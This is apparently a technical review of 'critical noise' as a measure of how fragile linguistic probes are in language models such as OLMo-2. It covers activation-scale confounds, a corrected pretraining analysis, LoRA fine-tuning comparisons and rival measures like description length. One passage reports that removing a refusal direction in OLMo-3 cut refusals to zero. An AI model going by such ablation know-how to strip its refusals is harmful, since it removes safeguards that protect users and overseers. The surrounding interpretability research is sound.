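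The outlier might even make the model's *output* more robust. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations keep a representation away from the points where the network's units switch on or off. In a small GPT, 59% of predictions stayed the same under an adversarial attack. That fell to 2% when the team zeroed the four largest activations, but only to 57% when it zeroed four random ones. Zeroing the largest also cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the instability may just come from damage to the model.

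This problem is probably milder in the OLMo models that the fragility paper studies. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, although an earlier OLMo of the same size had them. RMS normalization is therefore a more reasonable choice for OLMo-2 than for Llama or Qwen, but the shape may still change across layers or during training.

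### Standardizing and whitening

Two stronger corrections account for the shape of the activations' distribution. Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate has the same spread. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so the activations spread equally in every direction. Adding equal noise to whitened activations is the same as adding noise to the raw activations in proportion to how much they already vary in each direction.

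Standardizing can be an improvement. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five "rogue" coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between words in four older language models. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most. After standardizing, similarities matched human judgments better.

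Applied to the invented layers, however, the corrections remove more than the nuisance:

| Layer | Raw σ* | RMS-normalized | Standardized | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 coordinates at ±1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| One coordinate at ±4, 15 empty | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 16 coordinates at ±8 | 126 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 coordinates at ±1, one unrelated at ±100 | 15.8 | 0.65 | 15.8 | 3.9 |

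Standardizing corrects for the outlier and happens to separate the spread-out property from the concentrated one. But it also shrinks a coordinate at ±4 to ±1 and would enlarge one at ±0.01 to ±1, so a strong signal and a barely present one end up the same size. Whitening makes all four layers identical.

In a real layer, the sentences within each class also differ, so whitening would leave some differences. If the margins are normally distributed, a probe with 95% accuracy has a whitened $\sigma^*$ of about 3.3, and a perfect probe with no spread has 3.9. All probes with accuracy above 95% fall within that narrow range, which brings back the saturation that critical noise was meant to avoid. One could instead whiten by the spread *within* each class. The 95% probe would then have a $\sigma^*$ of about 6.4, and a probe whose average margin is four times the spread would have about 15.8.

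Either version needs more data than the probe does. The 384 training sentences can vary in at most 383 directions, so at least 1,665 of the layer's 2,048 directions would have a measured variance of zero, and whitening would divide by that zero. An experimenter would need much more text or some assumption about those directions. The revised fragility paper includes no whitened control, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the differences that remain after RMS normalization with caution.

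Whitened noise would not obviously be fairer, because a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the direction controlling refusal in OLMo-3 was in the lowest-variance tenth. Removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgments almost unchanged. As raw noise increases, it swamps a direction like that long before it affects a high-variance one. Whitening would protect the direction, but would also magnify low-variance directions that contain only noise.

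In the calibration paper, two repairs led to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson tested how far the refusal direction lies within a space of moral directions, compared with control directions. After standardizing, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. After removing the outlier coordinates instead, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. When the repairs disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different token or in a different prompt format, since neither can be trusted.

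### Probe training

The fourth ingredient is a property of the probe rather than the layer. In the layer with 16 copies, a probe that reads only one coordinate is also 100% accurate, but its margin is 1 and its $\sigma^*$ is 3.9. More generally, a probe whose weights have a cosine similarity $c$ with the best direction has a margin of $4c$ in this layer. The way the probe is trained can thus change critical noise fourfold without changing the activations or the accuracy.

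*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different 500-example samples of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between them. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), the directions of several probes with accuracies of 78 to 85% changed from one random seed to the next.

This could happen with Reblitz-Richardson's training recipe, which runs for 50 passes through the data with a fixed learning rate and no penalty on large weights. The main runs also did not set the random seed for the starting weights. Any part of those random weights that remains after training lengthens $w$ without helping to separate the classes, which lowers the margins. With larger activations, a probe trained the same way fits the training sentences in fewer steps and may keep more of its random starting weights, so a retrained probe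 might not show the exact eightfold increase.

Comparisons between layers would still be valid if training tilted the probe equally in every layer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Repeating the noise test along the difference between the two classes' average activations is a check that takes little compute. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction for 150 probes, training each probe five times on different parts of its data. The median cosine between the least similar two of the five was 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe weights and 0.99 for the class difference. The class difference may classify less accurately, because a trained probe can use some coordinates to cancel noise in others. But if two layers differ in critical noise along the trained probe and not along the class difference, the cause may be the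 probe's training rather than how the layers store the property.

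## Fragility and accuracy across pre-training

Probing accuracy can stop rising long before training ends, and Reblitz-Richardson proposed critical noise mainly as a way to see what happens afterwards. The evidence comes from the early pre-training of OLMo-2 1B, the phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The argument has four premises:

1. Probing accuracy reaches its ceiling early in training.
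2. The geometry of the representation goes on changing after that.
3. Critical noise registers this change.
4. What critical noise registers is not an artifact of something simpler, such as activation scale.

Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, and trained a new probe on the moral/neutral pairs at each of the 16 layers. By step 36,000 the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 2.2 trillion used for the finished model. The study therefore covers only the start of a single pre-training run.

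### Accuracy levels off by step 4,000

Mean accuracy over the layers was 59% before training, 73% at step 1,000, 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. With 96 test sentences per layer, the gain after step 4,000 is about one more correct sentence per layer, so the first premise holds for this dataset.

The dataset is easy, though, since a word-only classifier reaches 86%. Reblitz-Richardson ran the same kind of probe on three other datasets. One pairs positive sentences with negative ones, and another pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The third, the compositional dataset, has 200 pairs in which the moral meaning depends on a combination of mild words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother.

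| Dataset | Word-only classifier | Step at which the probe passes 70% | Probe's plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral/neutral | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Compositional | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammaticality | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes this as emergence in stages, with morally loaded words first and combinations of words later. But the word-only scores follow the same order, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that onset times alone can't separate the two explanations. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) found that BERT-type models learn syntax early, whereas here it comes last. The tasks differ a lot, though. The syntactic probes in *Subspace Chronicles* label individual tokens, while Reblitz-Richardson's has to detect a misplaced word from an average over all the tokens, which discards much of the information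 about word order.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the model learns more than vocabulary. The experimenter trains a probe on three of the four constructions in the compositional pairs and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the other three. Transfer accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, then hardly changed. It was 85% in the finished model, compared with 60% for a word-only classifier.

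All of this evidence for stages comes from accuracy on better-designed datasets, not from critical noise. Accuracy on the transfer test keeps changing for about 5,000 steps after the standard probe's accuracy levels off. It then levels off too, so a harder test delays saturation but does not prevent it.

### Do representations keep changing?

Critical noise can't establish the second premise, because whether it tracks geometry is the point in dispute. Two other studies provide independent evidence.

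Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia, another family of models with public checkpoints. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a representation uses. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

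Like the participation ratio, effective rank is higher the more evenly the variance is spread. The model's prediction error fell almost steadily, but effective rank collapsed in a short initial phase, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank as variance concentrated along the main directions. Effective rank in intermediate layers followed the same pattern.

Their checkpoints span about 4 trillion tokens, and much of this change may therefore come after the 76 billion tokens covered by the fragility study. Effective rank also describes the representation as a whole, so the arrangement of activations could change a great deal while the distinction between "betrayed" and "greeted" stayed the same.

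Müller-Eberstein and colleagues come closer to the premise because they followed particular properties. They trained probes for nine language tasks on models with five different random initializations, over 2 million training steps. For part of speech and topic, the probes' scores reached 90% of their final level within 10,000 steps. They also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A shorter code means the property is easier to extract. For part of speech, codelength kept falling after the score had converged.

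The probe directions also kept turning, by about 45° between consecutive checkpoints during the steepest learning and by 5 to 20° at the end. Some of that turning may come from retraining the probes, since probe directions vary even on fixed activations. But the codelength and direction results together are good evidence that a property's encoding can change after its score has stopped changing.

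The second premise is therefore plausible for language models in general, but it has no independent confirmation for the moral distinction in OLMo-2 1B. Codelength is another candidate, besides critical noise, for measuring what happens after accuracy saturates.

### What the raw measurements showed

In the first version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported these values, with the layers grouped into three bands by depth:

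| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean σ* | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 7.81 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 6.12 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The rise in mean critical noise up to step 4,000 gives little information beyond accuracy, which rises at the same time. Part of the rise reflects probes getting above the 60% threshold. Mean critical noise then falls by more than a third while accuracy stays flat. By step 36,000, the late layers also tolerate more than five times as much noise as the early ones, although the probes are about equally accurate. This was the central evidence that fragility detects differences that accuracy misses.

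At step 4,000, every layer's critical noise is at the top of the noise grid, so the table understates how far it later falls. On the revised paper's longer grid, mean critical noise falls from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, and late layers tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones.

Adding higher noise levels can't lower a layer's critical noise, so the drop in the final value from 6.12 to 4.7 must have another cause, such as newly trained probes or new noise draws. Repeating the measurement can evidently shift the mean by at least 1.4. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the decline from 18.3 to 4.7.

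The compositional probe seemed to confirm the decline. Its critical noise, averaged over four random seeds, fell from 5.11 to about 2.5. Reblitz-Richardson's decision rule for steps 7,000 to 30,000 required a drop of at least 1.0 that also exceeded the spread between seeds. The drop met both conditions, since it was 2.19 (from 4.65 to 2.46) and the larger of the two standard deviations was 0.84.

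The seeds determined which pairs were in the test set and, in three of the four runs, also set the probe's starting weights. All four runs used the same checkpoints of the same model. The replication shows that the decline doesn't depend on one particular split of the data, but it would not reveal an error that affects every split.

Reblitz-Richardson suggested two explanations for the compositional decline. The representation might gradually become brittle because ordinary text seldom reinforces it, or a probe with 77% accuracy might have less room to fall before it reaches the threshold.

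Reblitz-Richardson describes a sparser run on OLMo-3 7B, with five checkpoints over about 1.4 million steps, as a reproduction, but it gives weaker support than that suggests. Mean critical noise was 2.68 before training, 5.14 at step 353,000 and about 5.3 from then on. The difference between depths reappeared, with critical noise of about 2.0 in the early layers, 6.2 in the middle and 10.0 in the late ones, but the decline did not. The run has no checkpoints between the start of training and step 353,000, so it could have missed a decline there. Over the remaining million steps, critical noise was as flat as saturated accuracy would be.

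Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the most robust layer in this model moved from layer 1 to 15, 16 and then 10. At the last two checkpoints, the late layers average about 10.0, the highest value on the grid, so layer 10 can at best tie with them. The position of layer 10 is therefore weak evidence of where the encoding is strongest.

### The correction

In the limitations section of the first version, Reblitz-Richardson already warned that activation scale might drift across layers and checkpoints, and said it would undercut the finding if the depth gradient vanished under RMS-normalized noise. That control had not yet been run when the paper appeared.

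Reblitz-Richardson found that the RMS of the activations grew about eightfold from early to late layers. That growth alone would make late layers look about eight times as robust as early ones.

OLMo-2's design makes growth of this kind unsurprising. As *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the model family, describes, the attention part of each layer updates the activation $x$ by

$$h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x)).$$

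RMSNorm rescales a vector to an RMS of 1 and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The feed-forward part of the layer adds a normalized vector in the same way, so each layer makes two additions to a running total that nothing rescales between layers. The sixteen layers make 32 additions. Ignoring the vector that each token starts with, additions of equal size would make the total four times as long after the last layer as after the first if they pointed in unrelated directions, and sixteen times as long if they all pointed the same way. Eightfold growth is well within that range.

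After normalization, the ratio of late to early critical noise falls from between 7 and 15 to about 2. Critical noise follows the expected order, highest in late layers and lowest in early ones, at 29 of the 37 checkpoints. Chance would give one in six, so some difference between depths may be real, though neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim a difference, because RMS normalization corrects for scale but not for the shape of the distribution.

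With normalization, the decline over training disappears. Normalized critical noise is 13.8 where accuracy levels off and 15.0 at the end. For the compositional probe, normalization reverses the trend. Raw critical noise falls from 6.6 to 1.8, while the normalized value rises from 4.1 to 5.9. Neither of the two suggested explanations for the compositional decline is therefore needed.

| | First version, June 2026 | Revised version |
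|---|---|---|
| Highest noise level | 10 | 100 |
| Mean raw σ*, step 4,000 to step 36,000 | 10.0 to 6.12 | 18.3 to 4.7 |
| Mean normalized σ* over the same period | Not measured | 13.8 to 15.0 |
| Late/early ratio, raw | 5.6 at step 36,000 | 7 to 15 |
| Late/early ratio, normalized | Not measured | About 2 |
| Reading of the depth gradient | Late layers encode the property more robustly | Largely an effect of activation scale |

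Reblitz-Richardson explains in the September 2026 calibration paper how the error was found. The project keeps a ledger of every number it has published. After publication, someone re-read the ledger without the history of the earlier working sessions and noticed the confound, which had gone unflagged in those sessions despite many reviews of the same result.

The calibration protocol that the September paper recommends played no part in the discovery, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that it would have caught the error in advance. The paper also acknowledges that it lists only failures that somebody caught, so it can't estimate how many others remain.

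The September account fully withdraws the claim of a decline over training. It also wrongly describes the late layers as more fragile. In the original table they are more robust, at 10.0 against 1.8.

The revised fragility paper describes the scale problem clearly in its abstract and new control section, but its discussion still treats the change in critical noise after saturation as evidence that margin and redundancy keep changing. The conclusion also repeats the first version's claim that the measure recovers what accuracy misses during training.

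### Comparing one layer with itself over time

Based on the correction, Reblitz-Richardson recommends using normalized critical noise for comparisons between layers and raw critical noise for comparisons within one layer, reasoning that scale is fixed within a layer. The revised paper extends this reasoning to the same layer at different checkpoints, but its own numbers suggest that a layer's scale changes over training.

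After step 4,000, mean critical noise fell to about a quarter of its earlier value in raw units but stayed flat in normalized units, so at least some layers' activations must have shrunk. A layer's raw critical noise is its normalized value times its RMS, apart from rounding to the grid and differences in probe training. If every layer's RMS had stayed constant, the early and middle layers, which lost robustness in raw units, would also have lost it in normalized units, and the late layers would have had to gain robustness to keep the normalized mean flat. Because the late layers have the largest activations, their gain would have outweighed the other layers' losses in raw units, and the raw mean would have risen.

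Dividing the raw mean by the normalized mean gives a rough estimate of activation size. For the standard probe, this ratio falls from 1.3 at step 4,000 to 0.31 at step 36,000. For the compositional probe, which uses different sentences, it falls from 1.6 to 0.31. The estimate is indirect because it is calculated from averages, but the results for both probes suggest that activations become four or five times smaller.

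Such a change is possible in OLMo-2 because the learned gains set the size of what each layer adds, and training can alter them. Scale drifts in other designs too. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) tracked the first block's output in models that had layers added during training. With normalization before each block, the RMS of ordinary tokens grew from 7.1 to 11.5, and that of tokens marking document boundaries from 119 to 425. With normalization after each block, both stayed below 2.5. Adding layers during training is unusual, so these figures don't carry over to OLMo-2, but they show that a layer's position does not fix its scale.

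Raw comparisons across checkpoints are therefore unreliable unless the experimenter shows that the layer's RMS has stayed the same. A table of RMS values by layer and checkpoint would be enough to check this, and would replace the rough estimate above with a measurement.

The raw decline still shows that noise of a fixed size makes the probe fail sooner at step 36,000 than at step 4,000, which would matter if real disturbances had a fixed size. But this happens because the activations are smaller, which one can find by measuring their length, without a probe or noise.

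### What the flat trend leaves open

In this study, neither version of critical noise meets both the third and fourth premises after step 4,000. Raw critical noise changes after accuracy saturates, but mostly because of scale. Normalized critical noise removes the effect of scale, but it changes little more than accuracy does.

That doesn't show that the encoding was stable, because the grid is too coarse to tell a stable encoding from one whose margins shrink by half. Because of the rounding, a layer whose true critical noise fell from 29 to 11 would be recorded as 30 both times. Conversely, a single layer that moves from 10 to 30 raises the 16-layer mean by 1.25, about the whole difference between 13.8 and 15.0.

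RMS is also an imperfect measure of scale if the distribution changes shape, and Li and colleagues found that it does. When they removed the 50 directions with the most variance from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, accuracy on science questions stayed at 95%. When they kept only those 50, accuracy fell to 33%. The highest-variance directions contribute most to RMS, yet the model could answer these questions without them. If training concentrates variance in such directions, normalized critical noise falls even if the margins stay the same, as in the invented layer with one outlier coordinate. A real gain in robustness could offset that fall and leave the trend flat.

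Computing critical noise exactly from the margins would remove the grid problem, and measuring the spread of activations along each probe's own direction would help with the shape problem. Both calculations need little compute. The checkpoints and code are public, and the original measurements on the 37 checkpoints, including the four-seed replication, took Reblitz-Richardson about 80 minutes on a laptop.

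## Models with equal accuracy and different fragility

The best remaining evidence for critical noise is a comparison of three fine-tuned copies of one model, since the decline over training turned out to be mostly an effect of scale. The three copies' probes are about equally accurate, but one copy's probes fail at lower noise. Reblitz-Richardson reported this experiment in the first version of the fragility paper and re-analysed it in the revision.

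### Three copies of one checkpoint

All three copies start from OLMo-2 1B at step 1,000, when probing accuracy at the best layer was about 80%. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The copies differ in their training text:

- The narrative copy trained on 247,000 tokens of Aesop, Grimm and Andersen.
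- The declarative copy trained on 500,000 tokens of moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", generated from templates.
- The non-moral copy trained on 420,000 tokens of Darwin.

After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, new probes on the moral/neutral pairs gave these results:

| | Narrative | Declarative | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mean σ*, five-level grid | 7.38 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
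| Layers with a dip in σ* | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Training loss, start to end | 4.3 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 4.4 |

Accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 differ by only one of the 96 test sentences. The declarative copy therefore doesn't stand out in accuracy, but it does in critical noise.

Reblitz-Richardson at first treated activation scale as controlled because the copies share a starting checkpoint and are compared layer by layer. But fine-tuning can change the size of a layer's activations. In the re-analysis, the declarative copy's mean RMS was 2.21, against 2.42 and 2.45 for the other two, a difference of about 10% on average that reached 15 to 20% in deep layers. The revised paper gives these figures in an addendum, but its later sections still describe the design as holding scale constant.

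For the re-analysis, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the fine-tuning with the same texts and settings and computed critical noise in closed form from the margins. The declarative copy again had the lowest value, 2.90, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two copies. After RMS normalization, its value was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87. The normalized difference between the narrative and declarative copies was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

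Scale explains roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between the declarative copy and the other two. The declarative copy's critical noise is 29 to 37% below the others' in raw units and 22 to 27% below after normalization. The addendum says normalization removes about two-thirds of the gap, which somewhat understates the evidence that the gap is not only due to scale. Its estimate comes from the narrative-declarative difference falling from 1.34 to 0.44, but those two numbers are in different units. Dividing everything by a typical RMS of 2.36 would shrink 1.34 to 0.57 even if all three copies had the same scale.

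### How much the comparison can bear

The interval barely excludes zero, and it covers only part of the uncertainty. It comes from resampling measurements on one fine-tuned copy per text, so it leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs. Runs that differ only in their random seeds can diverge. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pre-training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes, and found two clear outliers, both in the largest size. Reblitz-Richardson's repeat eases this concern a little, since the declarative copy was lowest both times. The addendum also gives no interval for the difference between the declarative and non-moral copies.

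The texts differ in length as well as style. The declarative corpus is twice as long as the narrative one, although the revised paper describes the corpora as equal in size. Each run processed about 2 million tokens, or about eight passes through the fairy tales, five through Darwin and four through the moral statements.

The training and test material may also overlap. An early version of *DeepSteer* built its probing pairs from 300 declarative "moral seeds", and the declarative corpus expands a list named MORAL_SEEDS. The paper uses a later probing dataset, and nobody has shown that this dataset shares sentences with the corpus, but it would be easy to check.

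A more serious problem is that the accuracies come from each copy's best layer, whereas critical noise is a mean over all 16 layers. Copies with equal peak accuracy can still differ in accuracy at other layers, and critical noise falls when accuracy does. Suppose every sentence in a layer lies at distance $m$ from the boundary and the probe gets 75% of them right. Critical noise is then $1.91m$. At 70% accuracy it is $1.48m$, or 22% lower. A five-point difference in accuracy in the average layer could therefore account for a gap as large as the normalized one. Reblitz-Richardson's output files contain each layer's clean accuracy and critical noise, so checking this doesn't require a new experiment.

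The probes' accuracy was also well below its ceiling, at about 75%. The experiment therefore bears on whether equally accurate probes can differ in fragility, but it doesn't show what critical noise detects once accuracy has saturated.

Margins depend on the probe as well as the model. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) trains probes on the same frozen embeddings and compares them with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The probes' average margins differed from the SVM's by varying amounts. On images of handwritten digits, a search for label-flipping changes tended to succeed less often when the difference was larger (a correlation of −0.97). In the LoRA experiment, the probes' starting weights were random and unrecorded. Averaging over 16 layers should cancel much of the resulting variation, but it would not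 cancel a bias that depends on activation scale.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the declarative copy's fragility to memorization. The copy's training loss fell to 1.0, so it had largely memorized the templates, and the hypothesis is that these memorized patterns leave moral features with narrow margins in many layers. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. The declarative text is also less varied than the other texts and has much shorter sentences, and the large fall in loss suggests that the copy's weights may have changed more. Training a fourth copy on templated statements with no moral content ("Gravel is grey") would help show whether the moral content matters. If that copy's critical noise also fell, the templates would be the likelier cause; otherwise, it would be something about repeated moral statements.

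### Four sets of margins

Even if the declarative copy is more fragile, it doesn't follow that researchers need noise to find this out. Accuracy discards the size of every margin, so almost any measure that keeps the sizes could do better. The obvious candidates are the average margin and the probe's cross-entropy loss, which is the quantity that probe training minimizes. For a sentence with margin $m$, the loss in bits is

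$$\log_2\left(1 + e^{-\lVert w\rVert m}\right),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the probe's weight vector. A coin toss costs 1 bit, and a confident mistake costs far more. The following table adds the loss, with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, to the three invented layers used earlier to test the threshold, and includes a fourth with some errors.

| Margins | Accuracy | Average margin | Exact σ* | Loss (bits) |
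|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 1 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| All 5 | 100% | 5 | 19.7 | 0.01 |
| Half 1, half 9 | 100% | 5 | 19.3 | 0.23 |
| 95% at 5, 5% at −5 | 95% | 4.5 | 17.7 | 0.37 |

At a threshold of 0.6, critical noise is almost proportional to the average margin, so a researcher could use that average instead of the noise test and lose almost no information. This is at least roughly true of the fine-tuned copies too, whose closed-form values correspond to average margins of about 0.7 for the declarative copy and 1.0 to 1.2 for the others. The LoRA result is good evidence that margins can differ between models with nearly equal accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that noise reveals anything beyond the margins.

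Loss, by contrast, differs by a factor of more than 20 between the layer with uniform margins of 5 and the mixed layer, because it gives most weight to the sentences nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it. This makes loss more useful than critical noise for checking whether any sentences are at risk.

The loss, however, depends on $\lVert w\rVert$. If the weights and offset triple, every margin stays the same, and so do accuracy and critical noise. But the loss of the layer with margins of 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.07, and that of the layer with errors rises from 0.37 to 1.08, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the weight length that gives the lowest loss on held-out data doesn't solve this for the three layers without errors, because longer weights always lower their loss. The best achievable loss is zero for all three, so the measure saturates just as accuracy does. Comparing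 losses between accurate probes therefore requires a fixed weight length or a fixed penalty on large weights, and then activation scale matters again unless the experimenter normalizes it.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) show in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that a probe's accuracy only weakly constrains its loss. Subtracting the loss from the uncertainty in the labels gives an estimate of how much information about the property the probe has extracted. For two equally common classes, their bounds allow this estimate to be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit for a probe with 100% accuracy, depending on how confident the probe is. They also propose the margin as a definition of a good representation, and prove that for perfectly separable classes the estimate is within $e^{-d}$ of the true value, where $d$ is the margin. But they measure $d$ in units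 of the probe's score, so scaling up the weights increases it. The theorem gives a tighter bound for more widely separated activations only if the weights have a fixed length.

A high loss is also ambiguous. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) splits it into

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_\theta),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty in the labels, $I(T;R)$ is the information that the representation holds about them, and the last term is the probe's own error. Two layers may differ in loss because one holds less information or because its probe did a worse job of extracting it. Critical noise has the same ambiguity.

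### Control tasks

Researchers can also look beyond a probe's accuracy by testing the same probe on a task with no linguistic structure to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) build such a task for part-of-speech tagging by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags. A word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on this control task.

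On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivity is 26.0 and 4.5 points, so the second probe's score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

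Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. The random labels have to be designed around whatever shortcut the data contain. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the shortcut is a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gives all the states at a position the same random label and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For "betrayed" and "greeted", the natural control would be a random label for each contrasting word. Reblitz-Richardson instead uses a word-only classifier, which measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels but not how much the probe could memorise from the activations.

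Selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a language model through trained prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison. A baseline using randomly initialised models had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. To look up a word's random tag, a probe needs a representation from which the word is easy to identify, and how easy that is varies between layers and models.

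### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with codelength, the number of bits a sender needs to communicate the labels and the probe to a receiver. Both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. Because codelength includes the probe, it penalizes a probe that reaches high accuracy by being complicated.

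One way to pay is to send the probe's weights along with the labels it fails to predict. The other, called the online code, never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without compression, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

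$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The sum is the probe's loss on each new block, so a representation gets a short code if a probe can learn the property from few examples.

Suppose the 384 training sentences arrive in blocks ending at 24, 48, 96, 192 and 384. In one layer, the probe trained on 24 sentences encodes new labels in 0.05 bits each, so the code takes 24 + 360 × 0.05 = 42 bits. In another, the probe is at chance until it has been trained on 192 sentences and only then reaches 0.05 bits per label, so the code takes 192 + 192 × 0.05 ≈ 202 bits. Both final probes can have the same margins, and hence the same average margin and critical noise. Description length depends on how much data it took to find the direction. The final margins don't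 determine it, so the table of invented layers has no column for it.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with Hewitt and Liang's more complex probe, which has two hidden layers. Codelengths are in thousands of bits and were computed with the version that sends the weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
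| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is 64% longer. Accuracy at that layer favoured the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while codelength favoured the real tags in all ten. Layers 1 and 2 are close to the case that critical noise was designed for, since their accuracies differ by 0.2 points and swap order between random seeds. Their codelengths differ by about 20%, in the same order for all five seeds. This evidence for codelength is stronger than the LoRA comparison's evidence for critical noise because it uses nearly a million training labels and repeated runs, but it covers only one old model and one grammatical property.

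Unlike critical noise, description length depends on the number of labelled examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two representations in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. One contains a noisy copy of the label, so a probe does fairly well immediately but never improves. The other contains the raw data, from which a learner can recover the exact rule after enough examples. Description length is shorter for the noisy copy on a small dataset and for the raw data on a large one. They propose fixing a target loss and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. Critical noise is similar, but it fixes a target accuracy and measures noise instead of counting examples.

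### Do the rivals register change during training?

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that codelength for part of speech kept falling after the probe's score had converged. A larger study by van der Wal and colleagues did not generally find this lag. For most of its seven language tasks, score and relative codelength both levelled off around training step 10,000 of 143,000, except in the smallest models. The probes' directions kept turning, by about 20° between consecutive checkpoints even at the end of training. These results suggest that codelength sometimes, but not reliably, reveals changes after accuracy has levelled off.

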